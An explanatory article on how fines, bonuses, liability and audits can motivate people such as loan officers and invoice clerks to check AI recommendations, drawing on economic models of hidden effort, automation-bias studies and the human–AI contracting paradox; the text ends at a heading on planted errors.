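# Fines, liability and pay as incentives to check AI recommendations

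## What it means to check an AI recommendation, and who can be made to pay

Banks, insurers, hospitals and employers use AI systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to make it, and they rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. Catching mistakes takes work, which whoever set up the arrangement seldom sees, though they usually see the decisions and some of the consequences. Employers therefore pay bonuses for accuracy, regulators impose fines for errors, and courts award damages to people harmed by errors. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have studied whether such payments lead people to check more, and what drawbacks the extra checking has.

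Take a loan officer at a bank. An AI system has processed an application and recommends approval. The officer can do one of four things:

1. Follow the recommendation unchecked, and sign.
2. Check and then decide: open the payslips, ring the employer, recompute the debt ratio, and sign or refuse depending on what turns up.
3. Override without checking, on a hunch or out of a general dislike of the system.
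4. Work without the AI, and assess the application from scratch.

The officer is the decision-maker. The bank is what economists call the principal, the party that sets the pay or the penalty. A client, a regulator or a court can also be the principal. Checking, or verification, means spending time and effort to find out whether a particular recommendation is right. An override is any final decision that differs from the recommendation, whether or not the officer checked it first.

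Formal models tend to leave out the option of overriding the AI without checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let a worker do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI unchecked, or delegate it and verify. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) has the same three options. The omission is understandable, since someone with no other information gains little by contradicting a system that is usually right. But a payment rule can make the unchecked override attractive. Suppose the bank fines the officer for every approved loan that defaults, but not for turning away good applicants. The officer can then avoid all fines by rejecting every application without checking any of them.

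### Following right advice and overriding wrong advice

A decision-maker verifies correctly by following a recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers who study human–AI decisions call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measure it, and adopts a definition under which a person must be able to tell right advice from wrong and must act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. An officer who signs every recommendation will get good results if the system happens to be accurate, but is merely complying under this definition.

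Underreliance can do more damage than overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, made up of 20.8 percentage points where the advice was right and 9.7 where it was wrong. They ended up right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation unread. They had some ability to tell wrong advice from right, overriding 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones, but not enough to justify so many overrides. They also earned the same £2.50 whatever they decided, so they had no financial incentive to be careful. A principal who rewards overrides as a sign of diligence could easily end up rewarding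 mistakes.

### Why the principal cannot see the checking

The officer's signature looks the same whether they spent an hour on the file or no time. Economists call this problem hidden effort. The principal wants work that it cannot observe, so it has to infer from something else whether the work was done.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this problem among employers who use software to score job applicants. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager knows from training that every score needs a review. The manager reads the applications the tool marks green, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked on each one. Its test is whether someone with the authority, discretion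 and competence to change the outcome really considered it. Most of the employers believed they passed, but the evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise. The manager checks least where the firm is least likely to discover a mistake, because a bad hire becomes apparent within months but a good candidate wrongly rejected never appears in the firm's results.

Internal records occasionally show how much effort went into a check. Citing corporate documents, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer's system let them reject claims without opening the patient's file, and one medical director denied roughly 60,000 in a single month. Patients would have seen from their denial letters only that a doctor had signed them.

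Time is generally a poor measure of checking, and few cases are as clear as 1.2 seconds. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review supposedly AI-generated figures taken from companies' emissions tables. The correlation between reviewers' time and accuracy was below 0.04. Slower reviewers missed fewer errors once the researchers controlled for attitudes and demographics, so time carries some information, but probably not enough to base pay on.

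That leaves the bank with only outcomes to learn from. Five quantities determine how much it can learn and what it can do with the knowledge. The figures for the loan officer are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of checking one recommendation, in time and effort | £15, about half an hour |
| p | AI error rate: the probability that a given recommendation is wrong | 4% |
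| q | Catch rate: the probability that checking reveals an error when there is one | 75% |
| θ | Discovery probability: the probability that someone later finds an error that got through and traces it to the decision-maker | 20% |
| L | Penalty cap: the most that the principal can make the decision-maker lose | £3,000, a year's bonus |

An officer who signs 100 recommendations a month without reading them lets through four errors on average, of which 0.8 ever surface. An officer who checks all 100 lets through one on average, and 0.2 surface. If errors occur independently, the chance that no error from a given month ever surfaces is about 45% for the officer who reads nothing and about 82% for the one who checks everything. A clean month is therefore only weak evidence that the officer checked, and the bank may have to wait years to see whether the loans go bad before it knows the month was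 clean. For a single file, the chances barely differ, at 99.2% and 99.8%.

The same five quantities determine how large a payment must be to make checking worthwhile for the officer (the incentive condition) and how much the officer then earns beyond what is needed to make up for the effort and the next best job (the rent). None of them measures false alarms, the correct recommendations that a checker overturns, which is a real gap given what happened with the used cars.

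### Automation bias and rational non-checking

Officers may sign without reading for different reasons. One is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. An officer with this bias underestimates p, or reads the payslip without noticing that it doesn't fit the recommendation.

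The bias can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and 12 wrong in 40 is a high error rate, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic.

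The other reason is a judgement that checking is not worth the effort. An officer may know p exactly, and also know that a check takes half an hour and that an error will probably never be discovered. Signing without reading can then be a rational choice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) formalises a version of this. In its model (where θ stands for a bonus, not for discovery), a fully informed, rational person will accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, so long as the gain in accuracy is worth less than the effort. This happens in fewer cases as the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong grow relative to the effort. The workers in Huang and colleagues' model are also unbiased, and some of them still stop verifying. A slightly weaker ability to detect errors can be enough to make a worker stop checking.

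Experiments have trouble distinguishing an officer who is biased towards the AI from one who has calculated that checking is not worth the effort, because the two behave alike. The emissions task shows signs of both. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one flagged fewer figures, which suggests that they were saving effort. Their accuracy did not suffer, because they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than the sceptics did, which looks more like misplaced trust.

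Some of what researchers have recorded as automation bias may be people having no reason to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. In studies that gave experts a task from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, so a lack of incentive is unlikely to explain all of the bias.

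The distinction matters because someone who decides that checking is not worth the effort is comparing costs and benefits, and a bonus or a fine directly changes one side of that comparison. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that people solving mazes accepted fewer of a simulated AI's wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. An officer with automation bias, however, weighs the bonus or fine using mistaken beliefs. Someone who thinks that the system is wrong once in 1,000 files, when it is really wrong once in 25, will treat the risk of a fine as a fortieth of its true size. A larger fine also does little for someone who looks at the evidence and still sees what the system suggested.

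The best evidence on that last point comes from a study outside AI. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi a set of classic reasoning problems, including one on anchoring, the pull of a number just seen. Some students could earn a bonus of $130, more than a month's income. Response times were about 40% longer than with ordinary laboratory pay. Error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%, and only one of the six tasks, a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, showed a statistically significant improvement. In the notation above, the students accepted a higher c, but q hardly changed. Extra effort probably helps more with loan files, since comparing a stated income with a payslip takes patience more than insight. Where a check requires diagnostic skill, larger incentives may make people work longer without catching many more errors.

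### Who pays whom

A transfer is any payment, in either direction, that depends on the outcome. The common kinds of transfer differ in who pays, who receives the money and what triggers the payment.

| Instrument | Who pays whom | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | The employer pays the decision-maker | Doing the job, whether the decisions are right or wrong |
| Bonus | The employer pays the decision-maker | Good results, such as few errors over a year |
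| Contractual refund | The seller of a service or an AI system pays the client | Work that falls short of the contract |
| Regulatory fine | A firm, or sometimes an individual, pays the state | Breach of a rule |
| Professional sanction | The decision-maker loses a licence, standing or money; often nobody receives anything | Breach of a professional duty |
| Damages | Whoever the court holds liable pays the injured person | Harm that the error caused |

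A plain wage does not vary with the outcome, so it is not a transfer, but it still matters because an officer with a well-paid job has something to lose by dismissal. Professional sanctions fall on the person who should have checked, as when courts fine lawyers for filing citations that an AI system invented. Refunds, regulatory fines and damages more often fall on a firm, and the person who skipped the check may be unaffected.

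The Cigna denials show the difference between penalizing a company and penalizing the doctors who review its claims. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication for hospital doctors, two members of Cigna health plans sued the insurer in federal court in California, alleging that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said that it used the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. If the plaintiffs won damages, Cigna's doctors would have a new reason to open files only if the company then changed their pay, targets or workload. Still, there is a case for starting with the company, because the employer sets the workload, and at 60,000 denials a month nobody has time to check, however large the fine on the individual doctor.

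Damages for harm from an AI's errors can be paid by the person or firm that uses the AI (user liability) or by the firm that built it (developer liability). A developer cannot check a recommendation by calling the applicant's employer, but it can lower p.

The principal can take only a limited amount from an individual. If the loan officer's contract lets the bank withhold a £3,000 bonus and claim nothing more, then L is £3,000, even if the bad loan cost the bank £200,000. The bank could write a larger fine into its rules, but it still could not collect more than the bonus.

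## Theory: what it costs to make one person check

A bank that can fine its loan officer at most £3,000 can still give the officer a reason to check by paying a large enough bonus for good results. A bonus and a fine of the same size create the same incentive, because the officer compares their pay after a good result with their pay after a mistake. But the two cost the bank very different amounts, and a small model shows by how much and what the bank can do about it.

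### The incentive condition

Take a clerk in a firm's accounts department. An AI system reads each incoming invoice and recommends paying or refusing it, and the clerk decides. To check a recommendation, the clerk rings the warehouse and asks what arrived. The model is an illustration, its figures are invented, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The clerk handles one invoice, knows all the probabilities, and cares only about average earnings minus effort. The next best use of the clerk's time is worth nothing.
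- A check never casts doubt on a right recommendation.
- The firm pays by results alone, and an error that it does not discover counts as a good result.
- The firm pays more for a good result than for a discovered error. The gap between the two payments is D.

If the clerk follows the recommendation unread, the firm discovers an error with probability pθ. If the clerk checks first, the probability falls to p(1−q)θ. Checking therefore reduces the chance of losing D by pqθ, and it pays if

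pqθD ≥ c.

Suppose a check costs $5, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors and the firm discovers every error that gets through (θ = 1). Then D must be at least $5/0.04, or $125. On average, one check in 25 prevents an error, so preventing an error must be worth at least 25 times the cost of a check to the clerk.

Huang and colleagues derive nearly the same condition, but their worker has to redo the task after catching an error, which takes time, and may then get it wrong. The clerk has neither problem, because the only alternative to paying an invoice is refusing it. If correcting an error took another $20 of work, D would have to be $145.

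The required gap doubles whenever p, q or θ halves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which uses almost the same set-up, proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

### The rent, and how fines remove it

Suppose first that the firm cannot fine the clerk at all. The least it can pay after a discovered error is nothing, so it must pay $125 after a good result. A clerk who checks gets a good result 99% of the time and earns $123.75 on average, for $5 of effort. The other $118.75 is rent. It is exactly what a clerk who never checks would collect, since 95% of unread recommendations are right anyway, and the firm has to make checking at least as attractive as that. In symbols, the rent is

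c(1−pθ)/(pqθ).

If the firm can impose a fine of up to L, then for every dollar of fine it can cut the payment for a good result by a dollar and keep the gap at $125. The clerk's choice does not change, but both possible payments are a dollar lower, so the rent falls by a dollar. It reaches zero when L equals the expression above. In the example, the firm pays $6.25 for a good result and collects $118.75 for a discovered error. A clerk who checks then earns $5 on average, which just covers the effort, and one who does not check earns nothing on average. Economists who study these contracts usually assume a cap on fines for this reason. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) points out that without a cap, a principal could often pay nothing on average and leave the other party with all the risk.

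Rent only moves money from the firm to the clerk, but it leads to a loss when it makes checking so expensive that the firm goes without it. A check costs $5 in effort and prevents an error 4% of the time, so it is worth doing if an error does at least $125 of harm. A firm that can only offer a bonus for good results, with no fines, has to pay $123.75 per invoice to get that check, and will do so only if an error costs it more than about $3,094. When an error costs between $125 and $3,094, the firm won't pay for a check even though it would be worth the effort.

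A clerk's other job options can partly replace a fine. If the clerk could earn money elsewhere, the firm has to match it anyway, and can make that part of the pay depend on results. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, prove a general version for a principal who hires someone to investigate a question and can see neither the investigation nor its findings. When the principal cannot impose fines and the person hired is indifferent to risk, the principal can get the information without paying rent if and only if the person's next best option is valuable enough relative to the effort of learning. The more the person has to find out, the better that option must be.

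The loan officer's £3,000 bonus is enough to cover one fine, but not two. At the officer's costs and probabilities, the gap has to be £2,500, and a fine of £2,480 removes the rent. The bonus covers a whole year, or 1,200 files, and an officer who checks every file will still have 2.4 discovered errors a year on average. The first fine leaves only £520 to lose, so the officer has little financial reason to check anything for the rest of the year.

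### Paying for correct overrides

The firm's bonus for good results is expensive because it mostly rewards luck. A clerk who checks collects it on 99 invoices in 100, but checking changes the decision on only four. It is cheaper to pay the same $125 only when the clerk overrides the AI and the override proves right. A clerk who signs without reading then earns no bonus, while one who checks earns it 4% of the time. That averages $5 per invoice, which covers the cost of checking and leaves no rent.

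Under this rule, a clerk who overrides every recommendation without checking will be right 5% of the time and earn an average of $6.25 an invoice for no work. To prevent this, the firm fines wrong overrides. Since 95% of blind overrides are wrong, the fine must be at least $6.25/0.95, or $6.58. A clerk who checks never pays it, because in this model a check never makes a right recommendation look wrong. At exactly these amounts, the clerk does equally well by checking, accepting every recommendation blindly or overriding every one blindly, so the firm would raise the bonus and the fine slightly to make checking the best choice.

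The firm can do without even the small fine. *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) uses the fact that a payment that depends only on the state of the world cannot change what an adviser does, because the adviser has no control over the state. Here the state is whether the AI was right. If the firm adds $6.58 to everything it pays when the AI was right, the clerk earns nothing for a wrong override, instead of paying a fine, and earns $6.58 for correctly following the AI. The clerk's incentives stay the same, and the rent is $6.25.

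| Pay rule | Follows, AI right | Follows, AI wrong | Overrides, AI wrong | Overrides, AI right | Rent | Firm buys checking if an error costs it more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for any good result, no fine | $125 | $0 | $125 | $0 | $118.75 | $3,094 |
| Fine for any bad result | $6.25 | −$118.75 | $6.25 | −$118.75 | $0 | $125 |
| Bonus for right overrides, fine for wrong ones | $0 | $0 | $125 | −$6.58 | $0 | $125 |
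| Separate bonuses for right overrides and right follows, no fine | $6.58 | $0 | $125 | $0 | $6.25 | $281 |

In the last row, the lowest payment in each state is zero. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this form of contract is the cheapest when fines are banned and the person hired has no good alternative. It cuts the rent by about 95% compared with the first row, just because the firm pays different amounts for a correct override and a correct follow. So an employer that cannot fine its staff can do much better than $3,094 if it can learn who was right in each case.

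That condition is hard to meet. A firm will find out if its clerk refuses a valid invoice, because the supplier will complain, but a bank that turns down a loan applicant never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. If the firm learned the truth about only one override in ten, the bonus would have to be $1,250 and the fine about $66. If it never learned the truth, it could not use the rule.

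One way round this is to pay when the principal agrees with the override, for example after a senior colleague has looked at it. Whitmeyer and Zhang note that baseball scouts get bonuses when a prospect they recommended makes the team, and that headhunters earn a share of the salary if the client hires their candidate. They find that such contracts make some kinds of learning impossible to induce and can increase the rent. The principal's own decision may also suffer, because a bank has a reason to disagree with its officer if it owes a bonus every time it agrees.

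The rule also depends on the clerk having only two options. If the task were to enter the correct amount, the clerk could know that the AI's figure was wrong without knowing the right one. If only half of the clerk's corrections were right, the bonus would have to double to $250.

False alarms do the most damage. Suppose that a check also casts doubt on 5% of the right recommendations. The payments rise only slightly, to about $133 for the bonus and $7 for the fine. But right recommendations are so common that false alarms now outnumber true ones, by 4.75 to 4 in every 100 invoices. When the clerk has a doubt, the AI is wrong only 46% of the time. If refusing a valid invoice does as much harm as paying a bad one, the firm would be better off if the clerk ignored these doubts, but it is paying the clerk to act on them. The problem was worse for the people judging used-car prices, because about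 two-thirds of their overrides were wrong.

### Lopsided penalties

The trouble with false alarms comes from how the contract treats the two possible mistakes. Let F be what a person loses by following a wrong recommendation and G what they lose by overriding a right one, counting a missed bonus as a loss. Someone who believes that the AI is wrong with probability x expects to lose xF by following and (1−x)G by overriding. They override when

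x > G/(F+G).

If the penalties F and G are equal, the person overrides when the AI is more likely wrong than right. If G is zero, the person overrides whenever they have any doubt. For example, a loan officer who is fined for defaults but not for refusals turns everyone down. If F is zero, the person never overrides.

The bonus for correct overrides sets F at $125 and G at $6.58, which gives a threshold of 5%, deliberately matching the AI's error rate. At that threshold, someone who has not checked is indifferent between following and overriding, so whatever they learn from a check is as useful to them as possible. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove that a rule of this kind gives the strongest incentive when payments have to stay between fixed limits and the person simply chooses whether to make an effort. A graph of the person's expected pay against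 their belief forms a V with its lowest point at the belief they held before checking, so learning anything, in either direction, raises their expected pay. To design the rule, a principal needs to know only that starting belief (here p), not what a check might reveal.

Li and colleagues also looked at people who judge many items at once, such as students grading each other's work against a long rubric. Scoring every item separately and adding up the results can leave almost no incentive, because the limit on total pay leaves very little for each item. Letting the grader choose one item and scoring only that works better. A bank with £3,000 to spread over 1,200 files might consider something similar. However, the result assumes that the grader makes one decision about effort for the whole batch, whereas an officer can check some files and skip others.

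The threshold that best induces a check is usually not the best one for making the decision. For good decisions, F and G should be proportional to the harm each mistake does, so the threshold should be 50% if the harms are equal. A clerk who is 46% sure that the AI is wrong would then follow it, but a clerk who will follow the AI whatever the warehouse says has no reason to ring the warehouse. Li and colleagues analyse an arrangement that avoids this conflict. The firm pays the clerk to report doubts and makes the final decision itself, though this takes up a second person's time.

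Penalties can also be lopsided without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies judges and doctors who suffer an extra personal loss if they depart from a recommendation and are wrong. The loss may come from audits, public criticism, or the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, when both are measured against the recommendation. In the notation above, it adds to G. If the two mistakes are otherwise equally bad, an extra loss equal to the ordinary one raises the threshold from 50% to 67%, and an extra loss three times the ordinary one raises it to 80%.

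McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people then follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions, because they disregard information that the algorithm lacks. In some settings, giving any recommendation does more harm than giving none. In their example, a judge and an algorithm each hold one piece of the evidence about a defendant. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the judge faces no personal loss, the judge overrules a quarter of the algorithm's recommendations to jail. A personal loss twice the size of the ordinary loss from a mistake cuts that to an eighth, and the harm from mistakes in those cases rises by 25%. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm make the intimidating recommendation less often, or make no recommendation when it is unsure.

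Their judge gets the extra information without effort. When people have to work for it, a large G also reduces checking, because those who expect to follow the recommendation whatever they find will stop looking. An employer that investigates every override that turns out wrong, but never investigates when someone follows a wrong recommendation, therefore discourages checking as well as overrides.

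### Noisy outcomes and rent without a cap

In the models so far, the firm always eventually learns whether the AI was right. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) replaces the truth with a noisy signal of it. For example, a firm hires a consultant to predict a new product's long-term profits, but has to pay long before those profits arrive and can base the payment only on early sales. Xia proves that the firm can still induce any learning that is feasible for the consultant, provided the signal carries some information about every state, but the cost may be very high. With two states and two possible signals, the cheapest contracts pay only when the report and the signal agree, like those in the last row of the table.

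Even a small amount of noise in the audit is expensive. If the audit misjudges one invoice in ten, in either direction, the bonus for an override that the audit supports rises from $125 to about $141, and the payment for following the recommendation when the audit agrees rises from $6.58 to about $23. The clerk's rent roughly triples, from $6.25 to $19.80, because the clerk can now be paid for a wrong decision when the audit makes the same mistake.

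Xia also asks which signal an employer should prefer. In one example, one test is right 70% of the time in both states, and another is right 50% of the time in one state and 80% in the other. Neither test is more informative for every purpose, but it always costs less to motivate an expert with the first.

For tasks with a range of possible answers, such as estimating an amount, *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) shows that a cut-off is often the optimal way to pay an adviser when fines are capped and the budget is limited. The adviser earns the full bonus if the estimate is close enough to the truth, and nothing otherwise.

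All the rent so far came from the cap on fines, but rent can also arise without a cap. Whitmeyer and Zhang find it when the person hired dislikes risk and can leave after looking into the question. If that person discovers that their answer will probably be penalized, they may prefer to leave without giving it, and a contract that gives them enough reason to stay can pay them more than their effort is worth. If the person doesn't mind risk, the principal can keep them from leaving at no extra cost.

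Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, find another source of rent. In their main example, a government wants a firm to invest early, but the firm would rather wait to see the size of the subsidy. Subsidies are cheap for the government in good times and expensive in bad times. If the government could tie the subsidy to the date of investment, it would pay 8 in good times and nothing in bad times. Since it cannot, it pays 5 in good times and 3 in bad times, which leaves the firm with less to learn by waiting but raises the government's expected cost from 4 to 5.5. The firm gains nothing from this. But where investing early also makes a given subsidy worth more to the firm, Choi and colleagues show that the firm often earns a rent, even with no cap on its losses and no private information. The comparison with checking is loose, because the firm is tempted to wait for free information,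 while the clerk is tempted to skip information that takes effort to get. Still, the result shows that removing the cap on fines would not eliminate rent in every case.

### Rare audits and large fines

The firm can often choose θ by deciding how many invoices to audit. The incentive condition depends only on the product θD, so a firm that audits half as many invoices and doubles the gap in pay halves its audit costs without changing the clerk's decision. The condition would even allow the firm to audit one invoice in 10,000 with a gap of $1.25 million.

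This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in a 1968 essay. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of conviction, society does best to catch almost nobody and fine those few very heavily. A related formula sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham. For the clerk, D should therefore be the harm from an error divided by θ, so that the clerk checks exactly when checking is worth its cost. If the firm discovers one error in five, D should be five times the harm, and a clerk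 who cannot pay that much will check too little.

The main objection is that most people dislike risk. Becker believed that this strengthened his case, because a rare but enormous fine frightens such people more than a frequent small one with the same average. But he treated a fine as a costless transfer and made no allowance for the worry of those who might have to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) included this worry in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* and showed that the best fine may be well below the maximum. Becker was right that risk-averse people need a smaller fine to deter them, but they also need compensation for the risk, and they need more of it when the fine is rarer and larger.

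The clerk's case shows both effects. A check misses 20% of errors, so even a clerk who checks every invoice will sometimes pay the fine. The table assumes that the clerk would give up about $240 to avoid tossing a coin for $1,000, and that the firm can set a fine of any size.

| Share of invoices audited | Gap in pay needed, clerk indifferent to risk | Gap in pay needed, risk-averse clerk | Average pay per invoice, risk-averse clerk |
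|---|---|---|---|
| All | $125 | $121 | $5.04 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,250 | $972 | $5.28 |
| 1 in 100 | $12,500 | $3,965 | $5.86 |

A clerk who did not mind risk would cost $5 in every row, so the firm would audit as little as possible. With the risk-averse clerk, the best audit rate depends on the price of an audit. At $3 per audit, the firm spends about $8.04 per invoice if it audits everything, $5.58 if it audits one in ten and $5.89 if it audits one in 100. Occasional audits with fairly large fines can therefore still make sense when the clerk is risk-averse, but the extreme version of Becker's argument does not hold.

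Risk aversion can also distort what people report. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst's pay follows a standard formula for rewarding accurate forecasts. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, so a cautious enough analyst will say 50%, withholding useful information. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. With two possible outcomes, the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate still has its kink at the starting belief, as it does for risk-neutral people. The adjustment requires knowing how risk-averse the person is, which an employer could only guess.

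A principal who cannot impose large penalties can do better with a risk-averse agent, according to a numerical result by Lindbeck and Weibull that Liu and Saona cite. An agent who can win a bonus but cannot lose much is tempted to gamble, and risk aversion offsets that temptation.

Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey describes how authorities can use large fines without exposing careful people to risk, by fining only those who fell below a standard of care. If everyone meets the standard and the authorities make no mistakes, nobody pays, so the size of the fine does not matter to those who comply. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the risk returns once mistakes are possible. To fine the clerk this way, the firm would have to know whether the clerk rang the warehouse, and it pays by results because it does not know this. Phone records might show that a call took place, but not whether the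 clerk asked the right question.

Very large fines also tend to lower the chance that anyone will pay them. Polinsky and Shavell cite work showing that juries may be less willing to convict when the penalty is severe, and that offenders try harder to avoid detection. A clerk who faces a $12,500 fine for a bad payment has a strong reason to hide it, which reduces θ just when the firm is relying on it. In *The Fairness of Sanctions*, Polinsky and Shavell add that people regard extreme penalties for ordinary failings as unfair. When they account for this, the best fine is generally not extreme, although the best audit rate may be higher or lower than before.

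## Theory: why checking costs more to induce as AI errors become rare

A check prevents harm only when the AI is wrong, so a more accurate AI gives the clerk less reason to ring the warehouse. The gap in pay needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $125 at an error rate of 5% to $625 at 1% and $6,250 at 0.1%. If the firm cannot fine the clerk and pays the same bonus for every good result, it pays nearly all of that gap on almost every invoice.

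### The human–AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may rationally respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results.

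The clerk's employer might do any of these. Suppose an error costs the firm $10,000, and the firm can use only a bonus for good results, not fines. The table shows the clerk's pay plus the average harm from errors that get through.

| AI error rate | Cost per invoice with checking | Cost per invoice without checking | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $224 | $500 | Checking |
| 3% | $267 | $300 | Checking |
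| 2% | $351 | $200 | No checking |
| 1% | $644 | $100 | No checking |

A firm with the 5% system would refuse a free upgrade to the 3% system, because its costs would rise from $224 to $267. An upgrade to 2% would save it money, but only because it would stop paying for checks. It would then suffer an average of $160 of harm per invoice, which $5 of effort could have prevented.

The firm prefers a worse AI only because of the clerk's rent. If the firm could impose large enough fines, it would pay $5 for each check, and its total cost would fall steadily from $105 at an error rate of 5% to $25 at 1%.

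Other economists have reached similar conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes work by Athey and colleagues in which an organisation may limit its investment in AI reliability because it values the information people gather when they cannot rely on the AI. In Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025), workers and AI do different parts of an investment project. A better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker's rent rises.

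Bastani and Cachon suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of invoices overall, but 80% of its errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the invoices, such as handwritten ones. The error rate within that tenth is 8%, so the gap in pay needed to induce checking there falls from $625 to $78. The firm would have to accept the remaining errors, because nobody would check the other invoices.

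Making checks easier also helps, as Cachon points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. If the firm halved the effort of a check by putting the warehouse's delivery records on the clerk's screen, the gap would halve too. But it would double again the next time the AI's error rate halved.

### Why spot checks do not solve the problem

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li prove two general results about pay for accuracy. In their model, a person chooses an effort level from 0 to 1 for each task. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and full effort catches them all. Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. Payments cannot be negative and depend only on which final answers are correct.

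The first theorem covers someone who is indifferent to risk and whose pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers. To keep that person's effort above some fixed level, the principal must pay on average at least

C/p,

where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

The second theorem allows risk aversion and any pay rule under which an extra correct answer never reduces pay, including bonuses for reaching a target. Average pay must then be at least

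μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ converts money into the person's satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this is simply a multiple of log(1/p). It still grows without limit, but much more slowly. When the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p rises a hundredfold while log(1/p) only doubles.

Both theorems apply to random spot checks. Suppose the firm audits one invoice in ten and pays a bonus whenever the clerk's decision was right. If the AI's error rate is 1%, a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading the invoice will still pass 99% of the audits. Crowdsourcing platforms often use gold questions, to which they already know the answer. The AI will usually get those right, so a worker can pass by copying it. Paying people when they agree with each other also fails, because everyone who copies the AI will agree.

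Without the ban on negative payments, a large enough fine would remove the rent. But the fine needed grows as the AI improves, from about $119 at an error rate of 5% to about $6,244 at 0.1%, and few clerks could pay that much.

The proof of the second theorem also requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every level of AI accuracy. A firm that knows its AI's error rate may do much better with a rule designed for that rate. Suppose the rate is 1% and the firm offers one bonus for a batch of 100 invoices with no errors. A clerk who checks them all has an 82% chance of earning it, compared with 37% for a clerk who checks none. A bonus of about $1,105 makes checking worthwhile and costs the firm about $9 an invoice, compared with $624 an invoice if it offered a separate bonus for each one.

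The firm has to use larger batches as errors become rarer. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1% and the firm kept to batches of 100, the cost would rise to $65 an invoice. Batches of 1,000, with a bonus of about $11,100, would bring it back to $9. This only works if the firm discovers every error and the clerk doesn't hear of any before finishing the batch. A clerk who learns on the tenth invoice that the bonus is gone has no reason to check the other 990. Long batches therefore suit work that someone can score all at once at the end. They don't suit loans well, because defaults appear one at a time over several years.

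### Planted errors

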